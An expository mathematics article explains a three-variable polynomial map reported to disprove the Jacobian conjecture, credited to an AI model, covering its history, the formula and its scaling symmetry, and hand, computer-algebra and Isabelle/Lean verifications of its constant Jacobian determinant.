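# The three-variable polynomial map that disproved the Jacobian conjecture

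## The Jacobian conjecture and what a counterexample must do

The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that if a polynomial map scales volume by the same nonzero factor at every point, then another polynomial map undoes it. Ludwig Kraus published a flawed proof of the two-variable case in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the problem again in 1939. It stayed open until July 19, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a three-variable counterexample and credited it to the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more variables. It is true in one variable, where the proof takes two lines, and still open in two.

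### Polynomial maps and the Jacobian determinant

A polynomial map takes a list of n numbers and returns another list of n numbers, each output being a polynomial in the inputs. The conjecture concerns complex numbers, and ℂⁿ is the space of all lists of n of them. A small example with n = 2 is

(x, y) ↦ (x + y², y).

If a = x + y² and b = y, then x = a − b² and y = b. So the map (x, y) ↦ (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, (a, b) ↦ (a − b², b). A polynomial map with a polynomial inverse is called a polynomial automorphism.

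The Jacobian matrix of a map contains its partial derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each input. For the example, the rows are (1, 2y) and (0, 1). The matrix at a point gives the best linear approximation to the map near that point, and the Jacobian determinant measures how the map scales volume there. In the example, the determinant is 1·1 − 2y·0 = 1 at every point, although the map bends the plane.

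A less transparent automorphism comes from following this map with a second one of the same kind, (p, q) ↦ (p, q + p²). The combined map is

(x, y) ↦ (x + y², y + (x + y²)²).

Its Jacobian matrix has rows (1, 2y) and (2(x + y²), 1 + 4y(x + y²)). The two 4y(x + y²) terms in the determinant cancel, leaving 1 again. The inverse is (a, b) ↦ (a − (b − a²)², b − a²), which is hard to guess from the original formulas. Composing more such steps gives automorphisms of any degree, all with constant determinant.

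That is no accident, and the chain rule shows why. Suppose F has a polynomial inverse G, so that G(F(x)) = x for every point x of ℂⁿ. Differentiating both sides gives

JG(F(x)) · JF(x) = I,

where J stands for the Jacobian matrix and I is the identity matrix. Taking determinants turns this into det JG(F(x)) · det JF(x) = 1. Both factors are polynomials in the coordinates of x. Degrees add when polynomials multiply, and the product 1 has degree zero, so both factors have degree zero as well. The determinant of F is a nonzero constant.

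A polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant is called a Keller map, after Ott-Heinrich Keller. Every polynomial automorphism is a Keller map, by the chain rule. The Jacobian conjecture is the converse, that every Keller map is a polynomial automorphism.

The conjecture is easy to prove in one variable. The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial f(x) is its ordinary derivative. If that is a constant k ≠ 0, then f(x) = kx + m for some number m, and the inverse sends t to (t − m)/k. In two or more variables, Keller maps can be nonlinear, as the examples above show, so this argument does not extend to them.

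Requiring the determinant to be a nonzero constant is equivalent to requiring that it never be zero on ℂⁿ. As Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, this follows from the fundamental theorem of algebra, which implies that a complex polynomial with no zeros is constant. A real polynomial with no real zeros need not be constant. For example, x + x³ has derivative 1 + 3x², which is positive at every real x but not constant. The inverse of x + x³ exists on the whole real line but involves cube roots. The conjecture doesn't cover this example because the derivative has two complex zeros.

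### Local and global inverses

By the inverse function theorem, a polynomial map has an inverse on some small neighbourhood of any point where its Jacobian determinant is not zero. A Keller map therefore has a local inverse everywhere, so Tao reads the conjecture as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility for polynomial maps.

For maps in general that inference fails. Take the map of the real plane

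(x, y) ↦ (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y).

Its Jacobian determinant is e²ˣ, which is never zero, so the map is invertible near every point. But increasing y by 2π takes the image once round the origin and back to where it started. The points (x, y) and (x, y + 2π) therefore have the same image, and the map has no global inverse.

One might hope that a constant determinant would cure this. It does not. On ℂ² consider

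(x, y) ↦ (eˣ, y e⁻ˣ).

The rows of its Jacobian matrix are (eˣ, 0) and (−y e⁻ˣ, e⁻ˣ), so the determinant is eˣ · e⁻ˣ = 1 at every point. Adding 2πi to x changes neither output, so every output the map attains comes from infinitely many inputs. The map fails to be a counterexample only because the exponential function is not a polynomial. Any proof of the conjecture would therefore have had to rely on the map being polynomial.

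### The two requirements on a counterexample

A polynomial map can fail to be a polynomial automorphism by sending two points to the same place, by missing some points of the target, or by having an inverse that is not polynomial, as x + x³ does on the real line. Over the complex numbers, only the first needs to be checked. Andrzej Białynicki-Birula and Maxwell Rosenlicht proved in 1962 that if a polynomial map from ℂⁿ to itself is injective, meaning that it sends different points to different points, then it also reaches every point and has a polynomial inverse.

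For Keller maps, part of the reason dates from Keller's 1939 paper, which showed that a Keller map is an automorphism if its inverse can be written using quotients of polynomials. Every injective Keller map has such an inverse. The 1962 theorem, however, needs no assumption about the determinant.

A counterexample is thus a Keller map that takes the same value at two different points, which is how *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) defines the term. Checking a proposed counterexample takes two finite calculations: expanding the Jacobian determinant to check that every term except a constant cancels, and substituting the two points to check that their outputs agree, which rules out an inverse.

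Van den Essen's survey *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture* (1997) presents the question as a many-variable version of Rolle's theorem. By Rolle's theorem, if a differentiable function on the real line takes the same value at two points, its derivative vanishes somewhere between them. For a polynomial map of ℂⁿ that takes the same value at two points, the question is whether its Jacobian determinant must vanish somewhere. The determinant does vanish for the folding map (x, y) ↦ (x², y), which sends (1, y) and (−1, y) to the same point and has determinant 2x, which is zero along the fold x = 0. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture must send two different points to the same point and have a determinant that is never zero.

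The fibre over a target point is the set of points that the map sends there. The geometric degree of a map is the number of points in the fibre over a typical target. The degree of the polynomials does not determine it. The map (x + y², y) has polynomial degree 2 but geometric degree 1, like every automorphism, whereas the folding map has geometric degree 2. The folding map's fibre shrinks to one point over targets with first coordinate zero, because the two preimages meet on the crease. Two preimages can never meet like this under a Keller map, since the map would not be locally invertible at the meeting point.

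Preimages can still disappear by going to infinity. A map is proper if no sequence of points going to infinity has bounded images. The exponential map above is not proper, because the points (−1, 0), (−2, 0), (−3, 0), … go to infinity while their images (e⁻¹, 0), (e⁻², 0), (e⁻³, 0), … converge to (0, 0), which has no preimage.

A counterexample must also fail to be proper, as Gao (2026) explains in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. Suppose a Keller map is proper. As a target point moves, its preimages move with it. They cannot collide, because the determinant is never zero, and they cannot escape to infinity, because the map is proper, so their number never changes. The source therefore lies over the target in a fixed number of sheets. Every loop in ℂⁿ shrinks to a point, which prevents the sheets from trading places when the target point goes round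 a loop, so two or more sheets would be disconnected pieces of the source. But the source is ℂⁿ, which is connected, so there is only one sheet and the map is injective. In a counterexample, then, some preimages must escape to infinity as the target point approaches a finite limit.

### From Kraus to the eve of the counterexample

The first attempted proof failed at exactly this point. Mathematicians long dated the conjecture to Keller's 1939 paper, but Rodríguez Díaz (2025) reported in *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture* that the two-variable statement was the main result of an 1884 paper by Kraus. He found the paper by searching a database for *Functionaldeterminanten*, the old German word for Jacobian determinants.

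Kraus fixed the value of the first polynomial and studied the input x as a function of the value of the second. In general such a function has several branches. He tried to prove that this one has a single branch by showing that no two branches are exchanged when the value circles a point in the complex plane. Where x stays finite, his argument works because the determinant is nonzero and the inverse function theorem applies. Where x goes to infinity, he changed variables so that infinity became the point s = 0 and repeated the calculation. This fails because the calculation needs the derivative of x at s = 0, but x is 1/sᵐ for some positive whole number m and has no derivative there. Rodríguez Díaz notes that controlling the behaviour at infinity is still the main obstacle for geometric approaches to the two-variable problem.

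Keller asked the question for polynomials with integer coefficients. Tzuong-Tsieng Moh, who worked on the two-variable case for decades, recalled that the name "Jacobian conjecture" arose at Purdue University in the late 1960s, after Oscar Zariski pointed out in a seminar that the assertion was still unproved. In the 1990s Steve Smale included the conjecture in a list of 18 open problems that was drawn up for Vladimir Arnold's sixtieth birthday and printed in the *Mathematical Intelligencer* in 1998 (van den Essen 2004, *Rondom het Jacobivermoeden*).

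By then the conjecture had a reputation for false proofs. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* entry counts at least five published ones, besides many that never reached a journal. Moh attributed three to Beniamino Segre. More appeared on preprint servers. *Infinite-dimensional algebraic varieties and proof of the Jacobian Conjecture* offers a proof in every dimension by treating the automorphisms and the Keller maps as two infinite-dimensional spaces and comparing their tangent spaces at the identity map. Han (2017), in *A proof of the Jacobian conjecture*, also claimed a proof in every dimension. One explicit counterexample in three variables refutes both claims without anyone having to find the faulty steps.

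One result that does stand is Stuart Wang's 1980 proof of the conjecture for polynomials of degree at most 2, in any number of variables. The proof is unusually short, and van den Essen's survey gives it in full. Suppose F has degree 2 and sends two different points p and q to the same place. If a point moves from p to q in a straight line at constant speed, taking one unit of time, the position of its image under F is a quadratic function of time. For a quadratic function, the velocity at the halfway moment equals the average velocity over the whole trip. The image ends where it began, so its average velocity is zero, and so is its velocity at halfway. That velocity is the Jacobian matrix at the midpoint applied to the vector q − p. A matrix that sends a nonzero vector to zero has determinant zero, so F is not a Keller map.

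For cubic polynomials, the velocity at the halfway point need not equal the average velocity, so the proof fails. It does work up to degree 2, so any counterexample must have degree at least 3. This bound rules out little, because *The Jacobian conjecture* (Bass, Connell and Wright, 1982) reduced the full question to maps of degree 3 by adding variables.

Sergey Pinchuk constructed a polynomial map of the real plane, with components of degree 10 and 25, whose Jacobian determinant is never zero but which sends different points to the same place. The Rolle-type principle is therefore false for real polynomial maps, even in two variables. The example did not disprove the complex conjecture, because its determinant is not constant and has zeros at complex points. Gao calls it an early warning, which seems fair, since it showed that a real polynomial map, like the exponential map, can be locally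 invertible everywhere without being one-to-one.

Several experts on the problem did not expect the conjecture to be true in general. Van den Essen, who contributed an essay called "To believe or not to believe" to the *Rendiconti del Seminario Matematico* (1997), thought that the conjecture might hold in two variables but that more variables were a very different matter. Moh saw hardly any evidence for it in three or more variables, and in 2011 Edward Formanek found strong evidence for two variables but none for the general case. By 2015 this opinion had reached a popular book, *Single Digits*. A passage from it, reproduced on Harvard University's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* page, described the conjecture as widely believed in two dimensions and suspected to be false in higher ones, though no one had yet found a counterexample.

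## The map Alpöge posted

Alpöge announced the counterexample in a single post on X on the day of the 2026 World Cup final. The post opened with "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false" and thanked two close friends, "akhil" for asking about the problem and "fable" for working during the match. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) identified them as Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, and Claude Fable 5.

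The rest of the post was a formula for a map from ℂ³ to itself, the value −2 for its Jacobian determinant, and three points with the same image. Alpöge gave no proof and did not explain how the model had arrived at the formula. *New Scientist*, in an article excerpted by Human Progress, reported that the counterexample was 216 characters long. The formula and the points were enough to verify it, because anyone with a computer algebra system could do the two calculations that a counterexample requires. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan (2026) shared the formula a little over two hours later and said it was easy to check, so there was no doubt about it. Mathew agreed that people could check it, but told Fortune (2026) that current AI models tend to supply the "how" of a result without the "why".

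Published accounts date the post to either July 19 or July 20 because of time zones. Alpöge posted the map on X at about 02:19 UTC on July 20, according to the time encoded in the post's identification number, which was 10:19 p.m. on July 19 in New York. Gao and *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) give July 19, while Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) give July 20 in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

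### The formula

Alpöge's map F sends a point (x, y, z) to the point (a, b, c), where

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Multiplying out the brackets gives

a = z + 3xyz + 3x²y²z + x³y³z + 4y² + 7xy³ + 3x²y⁴,

b = y + 3xz + 6x²yz + 3x³y²z + 12xy² + 9x²y³,

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map has only sixteen terms, and its coefficients are all integers no larger than 12. The highest-degree terms are x³y³z in a, 3x³y²z in b and −x³z in c, so the components have degrees 7, 6 and 4. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (Pissolato, 2026) gives the last degree as 5, but this is a slip, since the same passage correctly gives the leading term as −x³z.

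All three leading terms vanish wherever x = 0 or z = 0. In any counterexample, the leading parts must vanish together somewhere other than the origin. If they vanished together only at the origin, they would outweigh all the other terms far from it, so at least one output would be large there. The map would then be proper, which a counterexample cannot be. Pissolato proves that the leading parts of almost every polynomial map of given degrees vanish together only at the origin, so picking coefficients at random would almost certainly never produce a counterexample.

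Two shorthands make the formula easier to read:

u = 1 + xy and γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z.

With them, the map becomes

a = u(u²z + y²(4 + 3xy)),

b = y + 3x(u²z + y²(4 + 3xy)),

c = xγ.

So a and c both factor, and the long bracket in a turns up again in b.

The variable z appears only to the first power, so if x and y stay fixed while z varies, the image point moves along a straight line in the direction (u³, 3xu², −x³). These three numbers are never all zero, because u = 1 whenever x = 0. F is therefore one-to-one on every line parallel to the z-axis, and two distinct points with the same image must differ in x or in y.

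The factorization of c shows where the posted points come from. Since c = xγ, the third output is zero on the plane x = 0 and also on the curved surface γ = 0. On the plane, the formula shrinks to

F(0, y, z) = (z + 4y², y, 0),

which has the obvious inverse y = b, z = a − 4b². The plane x = 0 thus already covers the whole target plane c = 0, exactly once. Any point of the surface γ = 0 also lands in that target plane, so it must share its image with a point of the plane x = 0. Of the three points in the post, (0, 0, −1/4) lies on the plane, while (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) lie on the surface.

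### The scaling symmetry

The formula has a symmetry that is less obvious than the factorizations. Choose any nonzero number t and replace

(x, y, z) by (x/t, ty, t²z).

The product xy does not change, because the two factors of t cancel, and neither does x²z. Hence u and γ do not change either. In a, every term is an expression in xy multiplied by either z or y², so a picks up a factor t². In b the terms are multiples of y, xz and xy², each of which picks up a factor t. And c, which is x times γ, picks up a factor 1/t. Altogether,

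F(x/t, ty, t²z) = (t²a, tb, c/t).

Scaling the input in this way therefore only scales the output.

When t = −1, the rule is that changing the signs of x and y changes the signs of b and c and leaves a alone. This swaps the posted points (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Their common image, (−1/4, 0, 0), stays the same because b and c are zero there, so either point can be found from the other by symmetry.

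Other values of t turn the single triple into an infinite family. The three points

(0, 0, −t²/4), (1/t, −3t/2, 13t²/2) and (−1/t, 3t/2, 13t²/2)

all have the image (−t²/4, 0, 0). Now let t shrink towards zero. The image approaches the origin, and so does the first point. The other two go to infinity, because their first coordinates are 1/t and −1/t. A counterexample had to lose preimages at infinity somewhere, as Gao's argument about proper maps showed, and here the escape is visible in a formula.

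In *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture*, Shaska (2026) studied Keller maps with scaling symmetries in general. According to Shaska, the mathematician David Speyer and a user of the question-and-answer site MathOverflow had already spotted the symmetry of F. Shaska writes 1/t for the t used here, and so multiplies x by t and divides y by t and z by t². Up to such relabelling, this is the only symmetry of F that rescales the coordinates separately. The terms of c in x, x²y and x³z must all scale by the same factor, so xy and x²z must stay fixed, and the scaling of x then determines the scalings of y and z.

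F's symmetry shrinks x as y and z grow. If it instead multiplied every coordinate by a positive power of t, F would have to be an automorphism, as Shaska proves for any Keller map with such a symmetry. The proof again shows that the map is proper. It starts with a closed surface around the origin that each scaling curve crosses once, so every point far away is a magnified copy of a point on the surface. No point of the surface can map to the origin. If one did, all its magnified and shrunken copies would map there too, forming a curve of preimages, but the preimages of a point under a Keller map are isolated. The image of the surface therefore stays at least some fixed distance from the origin, so as points of the surface are magnified out to infinity, their images go to infinity too. The map is therefore proper, and hence an automorphism.

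This argument fails for F because scaling y and z up scales x down. In the family above, the points (1/t, −3t/2, 13t²/2) go to infinity both as t grows and as t approaches 0, but their images stay bounded as t approaches 0.

Shaska also shows that every two-variable Keller map with a nontrivial scaling symmetry is an automorphism, whatever the signs of the powers. A counterexample with such a symmetry therefore needs powers of both signs and at least three variables, and F has exactly three. This does not settle the two-variable case, since a counterexample there might have no scaling symmetry.

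### How much of the formula the symmetry determines

The symmetry excludes most of the terms that could have appeared in F. The scaling multiplies a term xⁱyʲzᵏ in the first component by t raised to the power j + 2k − i, which must equal 2. If the term contains no z, then j = i + 2, and the candidates are y², xy³, x²y⁴, x³y⁵ and so on. If it contains a single z, then j = i, and the candidates are z, xyz, x²y²z, x³y³z and so on. The seven terms in these lists with degree at most 7 are the seven terms of a.

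The other components work the same way. For b the power has to equal 1, and six candidates have degree at most 6:

y, xy², x²y³, xz, x²yz and x³y²z.

For c the power must be −1, and the only such terms of degree at most 4 are x, x²y and x³z. If terms containing z more than once are excluded, each component includes every term that the symmetry and the degree allow.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong (2026), in *Jacobian Conjecture: Making Sense of the AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, turned this observation into a proposition. They assume that the map has the scaling symmetry, that each component is linear in z, and that one of the highest-degree terms in each component is x³z times some power of y. The last assumption fixes the three degrees. In c, for example, the symmetry allows no factor of y with x³z, so the degree must be 4. The assumptions then leave only the sixteen terms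 of F. This is at best a partial explanation, because the condition on the highest-degree terms is taken from F, and the proposition does not explain coefficients such as 7 and 12.

Their version of the map looks different from the one Alpöge posted, though it is the same up to a change of units. Replacing y by 2y and z by 2z, halving all three outputs and listing them in reverse order gives a map that begins

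(x − 3x²y − x³z, y + 3xz + …, z + 8y² + …).

Near the origin, this version is approximately the identity map, and the scaling acts on its outputs the same way it acts on its inputs. Alpöge's version is approximately (z, y, 2x) near the origin, which reverses the order of the coordinates and doubles x.

The symmetry also makes the constant determinant less surprising. Tao pointed out that the Jacobian determinant of a degree 7 map in three variables can have degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and they must all be zero for the determinant to be constant. A general polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

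For a map with the shape of F, the count is far smaller. The components have degrees 7, 6 and 4, and differentiating lowers each by one, so the determinant has degree at most 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. Its degree in z is at most 2, because each component is linear in z and one column of the Jacobian matrix consists of derivatives with respect to z. The scaling multiplies volumes by (1/t)·t·t² = t² in the source and by the same factor, t²·t·(1/t) = t², in the target. The determinant is therefore unchanged by the scaling and can contain only products of powers of xy and x²z. This leaves eight possible terms without z, six with z and five with z². Apart from the constant term, all of their coefficients must be zero, which gives eighteen conditions.

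## Checking that the Jacobian determinant is −2

F satisfies all eighteen of these conditions, and its Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point. Expanding the determinant in x, y and z proves this, but the expansion is long and doesn't show why the nonconstant terms cancel. A change of coordinates shortens the calculation to less than a page.

### A proof by hand

Start with the points where x ≠ 0. There the numbers x, u = 1 + xy and γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z determine the point, because

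y = (u − 1)/x and z = (5 − 3u − γ)/x².

So x, u and γ can replace x, y and z as coordinates. F is then the map from (x, y, z) to (x, u, γ) followed by the map from (x, u, γ) to (a, b, c). By the chain rule, the Jacobian determinant of F is the product of the Jacobian determinants of these two maps.

The Jacobian matrix of the first map has rows

(1, 0, 0), (y, x, 0) and (−3y − 2xz, −3x, −x²).

Every entry above the diagonal is zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, 1 · x · (−x²) = −x³.

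The second map requires a, b and c in terms of x, u and γ. The third is simply c = γx. The other two both contain the bracket u²z + y²(4 + 3xy). Since 4 + 3xy = 3u + 1, the bracket equals

[u²(5 − 3u − γ) + (u − 1)²(3u + 1)]/x².

The second product in the numerator is 3u³ − 5u² + u + 1. Its first two terms cancel the 5u² − 3u³ from the first product, so the bracket is (−γu² + u + 1)/x². Now a is u times the bracket, and b is y plus 3x times the bracket. Therefore

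a = (−γu³ + u² + u)/x²,

b = (−3γu² + 4u + 2)/x,

c = γx.

The nine partial derivatives are:

| | with respect to x | with respect to u | with respect to γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2(−γu³ + u² + u)/x³ | (−3γu² + 2u + 1)/x² | −u³/x² |
| b | −(−3γu² + 4u + 2)/x² | (4 − 6γu)/x | −3u²/x |
| c | γ | 0 | x |

Because of the zero in the bottom row, expanding the determinant along that row gives only two parts. The entry γ contributes

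γ[−3u²(−3γu² + 2u + 1) + u³(4 − 6γu)]/x³ = (3γ²u⁴ − 2γu³ − 3γu²)/x³.

The entry x contributes

[−2(−γu³ + u² + u)(4 − 6γu) + (−3γu² + 2u + 1)(−3γu² + 4u + 2)]/x³.

Multiplied out, the two products in this numerator are

−12γ²u⁴ + 20γu³ + 12γu² − 8u² − 8u

and

9γ²u⁴ − 18γu³ − 9γu² + 8u² + 8u + 2,

which add up to −3γ²u⁴ + 2γu³ + 3γu² + 2. Adding the contribution from γ cancels everything except the 2. The second map has determinant 2/x³, and the determinant of F is

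(−x³) · (2/x³) = −2.

This proves that the Jacobian determinant of F is −2 wherever x ≠ 0. The formulas in x, u and γ divide by x, so they do not apply on the plane x = 0. In the original coordinates, however, the determinant is a polynomial in x, y and z, so it is continuous everywhere. Every point (0, y, z) is a limit of points (ε, y, z) with ε ≠ 0, where the determinant is −2, so it is also −2 at (0, y, z).

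A direct calculation confirms this. At (0, y, z) the Jacobian matrix of F has rows

(3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1), (3z + 12y², 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0).

At the origin, the only nonzero entries in the matrix are 1, 1 and 2, running from the top right corner to the bottom left. Their product carries a minus sign, because swapping the first and third rows would put them on the diagonal, so the determinant there is −2. Shaska deduces that the other entries are zero from the scaling symmetry. At the origin, a component can have a nonzero derivative only with respect to a variable that scales as it does, which pairs a with z, b with y and c with x. Once the determinant is known to be constant, the linear terms z, y and 2x therefore determine its value.

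At other points the matrix looks much less orderly. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), one of the three points in Alpöge's post, its rows are

(−9/16, −3/8, −1/8), (3/8, 25/4, 3/4) and (−17/2, −3, −1).

Expanding along the top row gives 9/4 + 9/4 − 13/2, which is again −2.

### A second route through two variables

Shaska's own calculation shows where the powers of x and γ go. The products bc and ac² do not change under the scaling symmetry, and in the new coordinates they contain no x:

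bc = 2γ + 4γu − 3γ²u²,

ac² = γ²u + γ²u² − γ³u³.

As functions of u and γ alone, they have a two-by-two Jacobian determinant, and it works out to −2γ². The map from (x, u, γ) to (c, bc, ac²) then has determinant −2γ³, since c = γx supplies one more factor γ. Recovering a and b from these products means dividing by c² and by c, which contributes a factor −1/c³ = −1/(γ³x³). Together with the −x³ from the change to x, u and γ, the product is

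(−x³) · (−2γ³) · (−1/(γ³x³)) = −2.

This version assumes that γ is nonzero as well as x, and continuity again covers the remaining points.

Shaska proves this more generally. Any polynomial map with the same scaling behaviour as F has a third component equal to x times a factor Λ that the scaling leaves unchanged. The map is a Keller map exactly when the two-variable determinant is a nonzero constant times Λ². For F, Λ is γ. The three-variable problem therefore reduces to finding two polynomials in two variables whose Jacobian determinant is a prescribed square, up to a nonzero constant. The square comes from the tangent lines of a plane curve.

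### How surprising the cancellation is

Tao counted 1,329 vanishing coefficients, which made the formula look to him like a "massive miracle". There are 21 · 20 · 19/6 = 1,330 monomials of degree at most 18 in three variables, and his count excludes the constant. A syndicated copy of his post gives 1,299 because of an arithmetic slip, but the version on his blog has the right number.

Tao compared the number of these conditions with 120 coefficients, which is the count for a single polynomial. A map has three components, so 360 would be a fairer number, though it is still far smaller than the number of conditions. Both counts are lower with the actual degrees of F. Components of degrees 7, 6 and 4 have at most 120 + 84 + 35 = 239 coefficients in total. Their Jacobian determinant has degree at most 14, so 679 non-constant coefficients must vanish.

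The scaling symmetry and the linearity in z reduce these to the eighteen conditions already counted, on sixteen coefficients. One of the eighteen conditions, that the coefficient of (xy)⁷ is zero, holds automatically. A term of the determinant without z must take a z-derivative from one component and z-free terms from the other two, so its degree is at most 12, while (xy)⁷ has degree 14.

Rescaling the three inputs and three outputs changes the sixteen coefficients without changing the map in any important way. This gives six scale factors to choose, but the scaling symmetry makes one redundant, so only eleven independent unknowns remain. Seventeen equations in eleven unknowns would normally have no solution.

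But the seventeen equations are far from independent. Five of them concern the terms with z², and a single relation takes care of all five. To see this, collect the coefficients of z in the three components, which are u³, 3xu² and −x³. The z² part of the determinant depends only on these and their derivatives. It is the determinant of the matrix with rows

(3yu², 3xu², u³), (3u² + 6xyu, 6x²u, 3xu²) and (−3x², 0, −x³).

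Expanding along the bottom row gives −9x⁴u⁴ + 9x⁴u⁴ = 0. This cancellation depends on the exponents 3 and 2 on u. With uʳ and xuˢ in place of u³ and xu², the z² part would be a multiple of 2r − 3s, which vanishes when r = 3 and s = 2. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, found the same powers when looking for such a map from scratch, by treating the determinant as a quadratic in z and dealing with its three coefficients in turn.

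The other twelve conditions, six on terms with z and six on terms without, do constrain the remaining coefficients of F. Changing just one of them spoils the result. If the term 4y² in a becomes 5y², for instance, the determinant becomes

−2 + 12xy − 12x²y² − 36x³y³ − 12x³yz − 12x⁴y²z.

Five coefficients that were zero are now nonzero, so the altered map is not a Keller map. F is still a remarkable solution, but the count of 1,329 cancellations greatly overstates the coincidence.

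### Checks by computer algebra

Most people who tested the map in the first hours after Alpöge posted it used a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas exactly instead of rounding numbers. The mathematical physicist John Baez (2026) wrote at 12:57 UTC on July 20, less than eleven hours after the post, that "a bunch of us" had already done the check.

Quantum Calculus' blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* checks the counterexample in three Mathematica statements. The first defines the components, the second compares the images of (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), and the third compares the determinant with −2. The program leaves out the third point in Alpöge's post because two points with the same image are enough to show that the map is not injective.

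*Certify* (Kirtchakov, 2026) checks the map with a script that uses SymPy, a free algebra library for Python. The script stops with an error unless the determinant is −2, the components have degrees 7, 6 and 4, and all three posted points map to (−1/4, 0, 0).

These programs establish the two facts that a counterexample needs, but the reader must still infer that F has no inverse. The reader must also trust the algebra system's routines for differentiating and expanding polynomials. Those routines are heavily used and this is an easy case for them, but a program that prints "True" doesn't give its user a proof to follow line by line.

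Repeating the calculation in an unrelated system reduces the need for that trust. Antonov, in *Jacobian conjecture counterexample by LLM*, worked in the programming language Raku, passed the symbolic steps to both the Wolfram Language and a JavaScript engine, and compared the results. The same error would have to arise independently in both systems to escape this comparison. Gao verified his identities, which cover F and several other maps, in exact rational arithmetic. An ordinary floating-point calculation could show only that the determinant is close to −2 at the points tried.

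The scaling symmetry allows a proof from exact values at a few points, without expanding the determinant. The determinant is a polynomial in xy and x²z, of degree at most 6 in the first and 2 in the second. On the plane x = 1 these quantities equal y and z, so the determinant is fixed by its values at seven choices of y combined with three choices of z. It is therefore enough to check that the 21 integer matrices given by y = −3, …, 3 and z = −1, 0, 1 all have determinant −2. One calculation covers the three with y = −1, since the matrix then has rows (−1, 1, 0), (−6, 4, 0) and (8 − 3z, −3, −1), and its determinant is −2 for every z.

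### The Isabelle proof

A proof assistant requires more than an algebra system does. The user states definitions and theorems in a formal language and supplies proofs, and the program accepts a theorem only if it can reduce the proof to basic rules of logic. The kernel, a relatively small part of the program, does the final checking and rejects faulty proofs, including any produced by errors in the tools that search for proofs.

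Ramos and colleagues added the map to the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library for the proof assistant Isabelle, in an entry dated July 20. They wrote the proofs with AI assistance, which doesn't affect their validity because Isabelle checks the finished text.

Ramos and colleagues define polynomials from scratch, as expressions built from constants and variables by addition, multiplication and whole-number powers. This guarantees that each component of the map is a polynomial. They define differentiation as a set of rules for rewriting such expressions. Since this is not the usual definition, they also prove that the rules give the derivative of calculus over the complex numbers.

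The central theorem is that the Jacobian determinant of F is −2 at every point. The proof lists all nine partial derivatives in x, y and z, expands the three-by-three determinant, and calls a procedure that proves identities in commutative rings. It uses neither the coordinates u and γ nor the scaling symmetry. Because the calculation requires no division, the theorem holds over any commutative ring with a unit, such as the integers or the integers modulo any number. Modulo 2, though, −2 is zero, so F is not a Keller map there.

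The next Isabelle theorems prove that the three posted points are distinct and have the same image over every field of characteristic zero, including the rational, real and complex numbers. These theorems require a field because the points' coordinates contain fractions.

Non-invertibility is a separate theorem, stated and proved in *Jacobian_Counterexample*, the source file of the entry. An inverse of F, by the definition there, is a polynomial map G for which both G(F(p)) = p and F(G(p)) = p hold at every point p. The file first proves that a map with such an inverse must be injective. If F(p) = F(q), then

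p = G(F(p)) = G(F(q)) = q.

Since F is not injective, it has no polynomial inverse. The argument uses only this easy direction, not the much deeper converse that Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht proved.

Some authors state the conjecture for maps with determinant exactly 1. The Isabelle file covers this version by multiplying a by −1/2 and leaving b and c unchanged. This changes the determinant from −2 to 1 and moves the common image of the three points to (1/8, 0, 0). The file also extends the result to every dimension above three, but it proves nothing about dimension two. It also doesn't prove that a typical target has three preimages, which is a stronger statement than the existence of one such triple.

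### The Lean proofs and what remains to be trusted

Other people used Lean, a proof assistant that many mathematicians use. Ramos and colleagues cite two repositories from July 20. Dean Cureton's formalises the counterexample in Lean 4, and Alex Harrison's combines an independent verification of the map with a Lean certificate. A third Lean verification followed on July 23, according to Lenz, a site that assesses factual claims. According to the verification's abstract, the conjecture is false in dimension three and, by a standard extension argument, in every higher dimension.

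How much a Lean proof guarantees depends on what it assumes. If a user leaves a gap by writing "sorry", Lean still accepts the statement, with only a warning. Careful authors therefore have Lean list every assumption a theorem depends on. *An algebraic proof of Colombo's difference-power determinant conjecture* (2026), which concerns an unrelated problem, reports a satisfactory list, with no gaps and only three standard axioms of Lean's logic. It adds that acceptance by Lean's kernel does not settle who proved a result first or replace peer review.

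Lean can save time on large calculations by running them as ordinary compiled programs, outside the kernel. Kirtchakov notes, in comments on a Lean project about quantum codes, that this means trusting Lean's compiler as well. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) discloses the same reliance for its own finite computations, which were too large for the kernel. The calculation for F doesn't need this, because it is only a three-by-three determinant with short polynomial entries.

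A kernel cannot check whether a formal definition means what its author intended, so it would accept a valid proof about a mistyped map or one that used a wrong definition of "inverse". For F, a reader can check the definitions easily. The Isabelle file includes a lemma that evaluates the formal expressions and displays the three components in ordinary notation, so a reader can compare them term by term with Alpöge's post. The definitions of the Jacobian matrix and of a polynomial inverse take only a few lines each.

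## Why the map has no inverse, and how many points share each value

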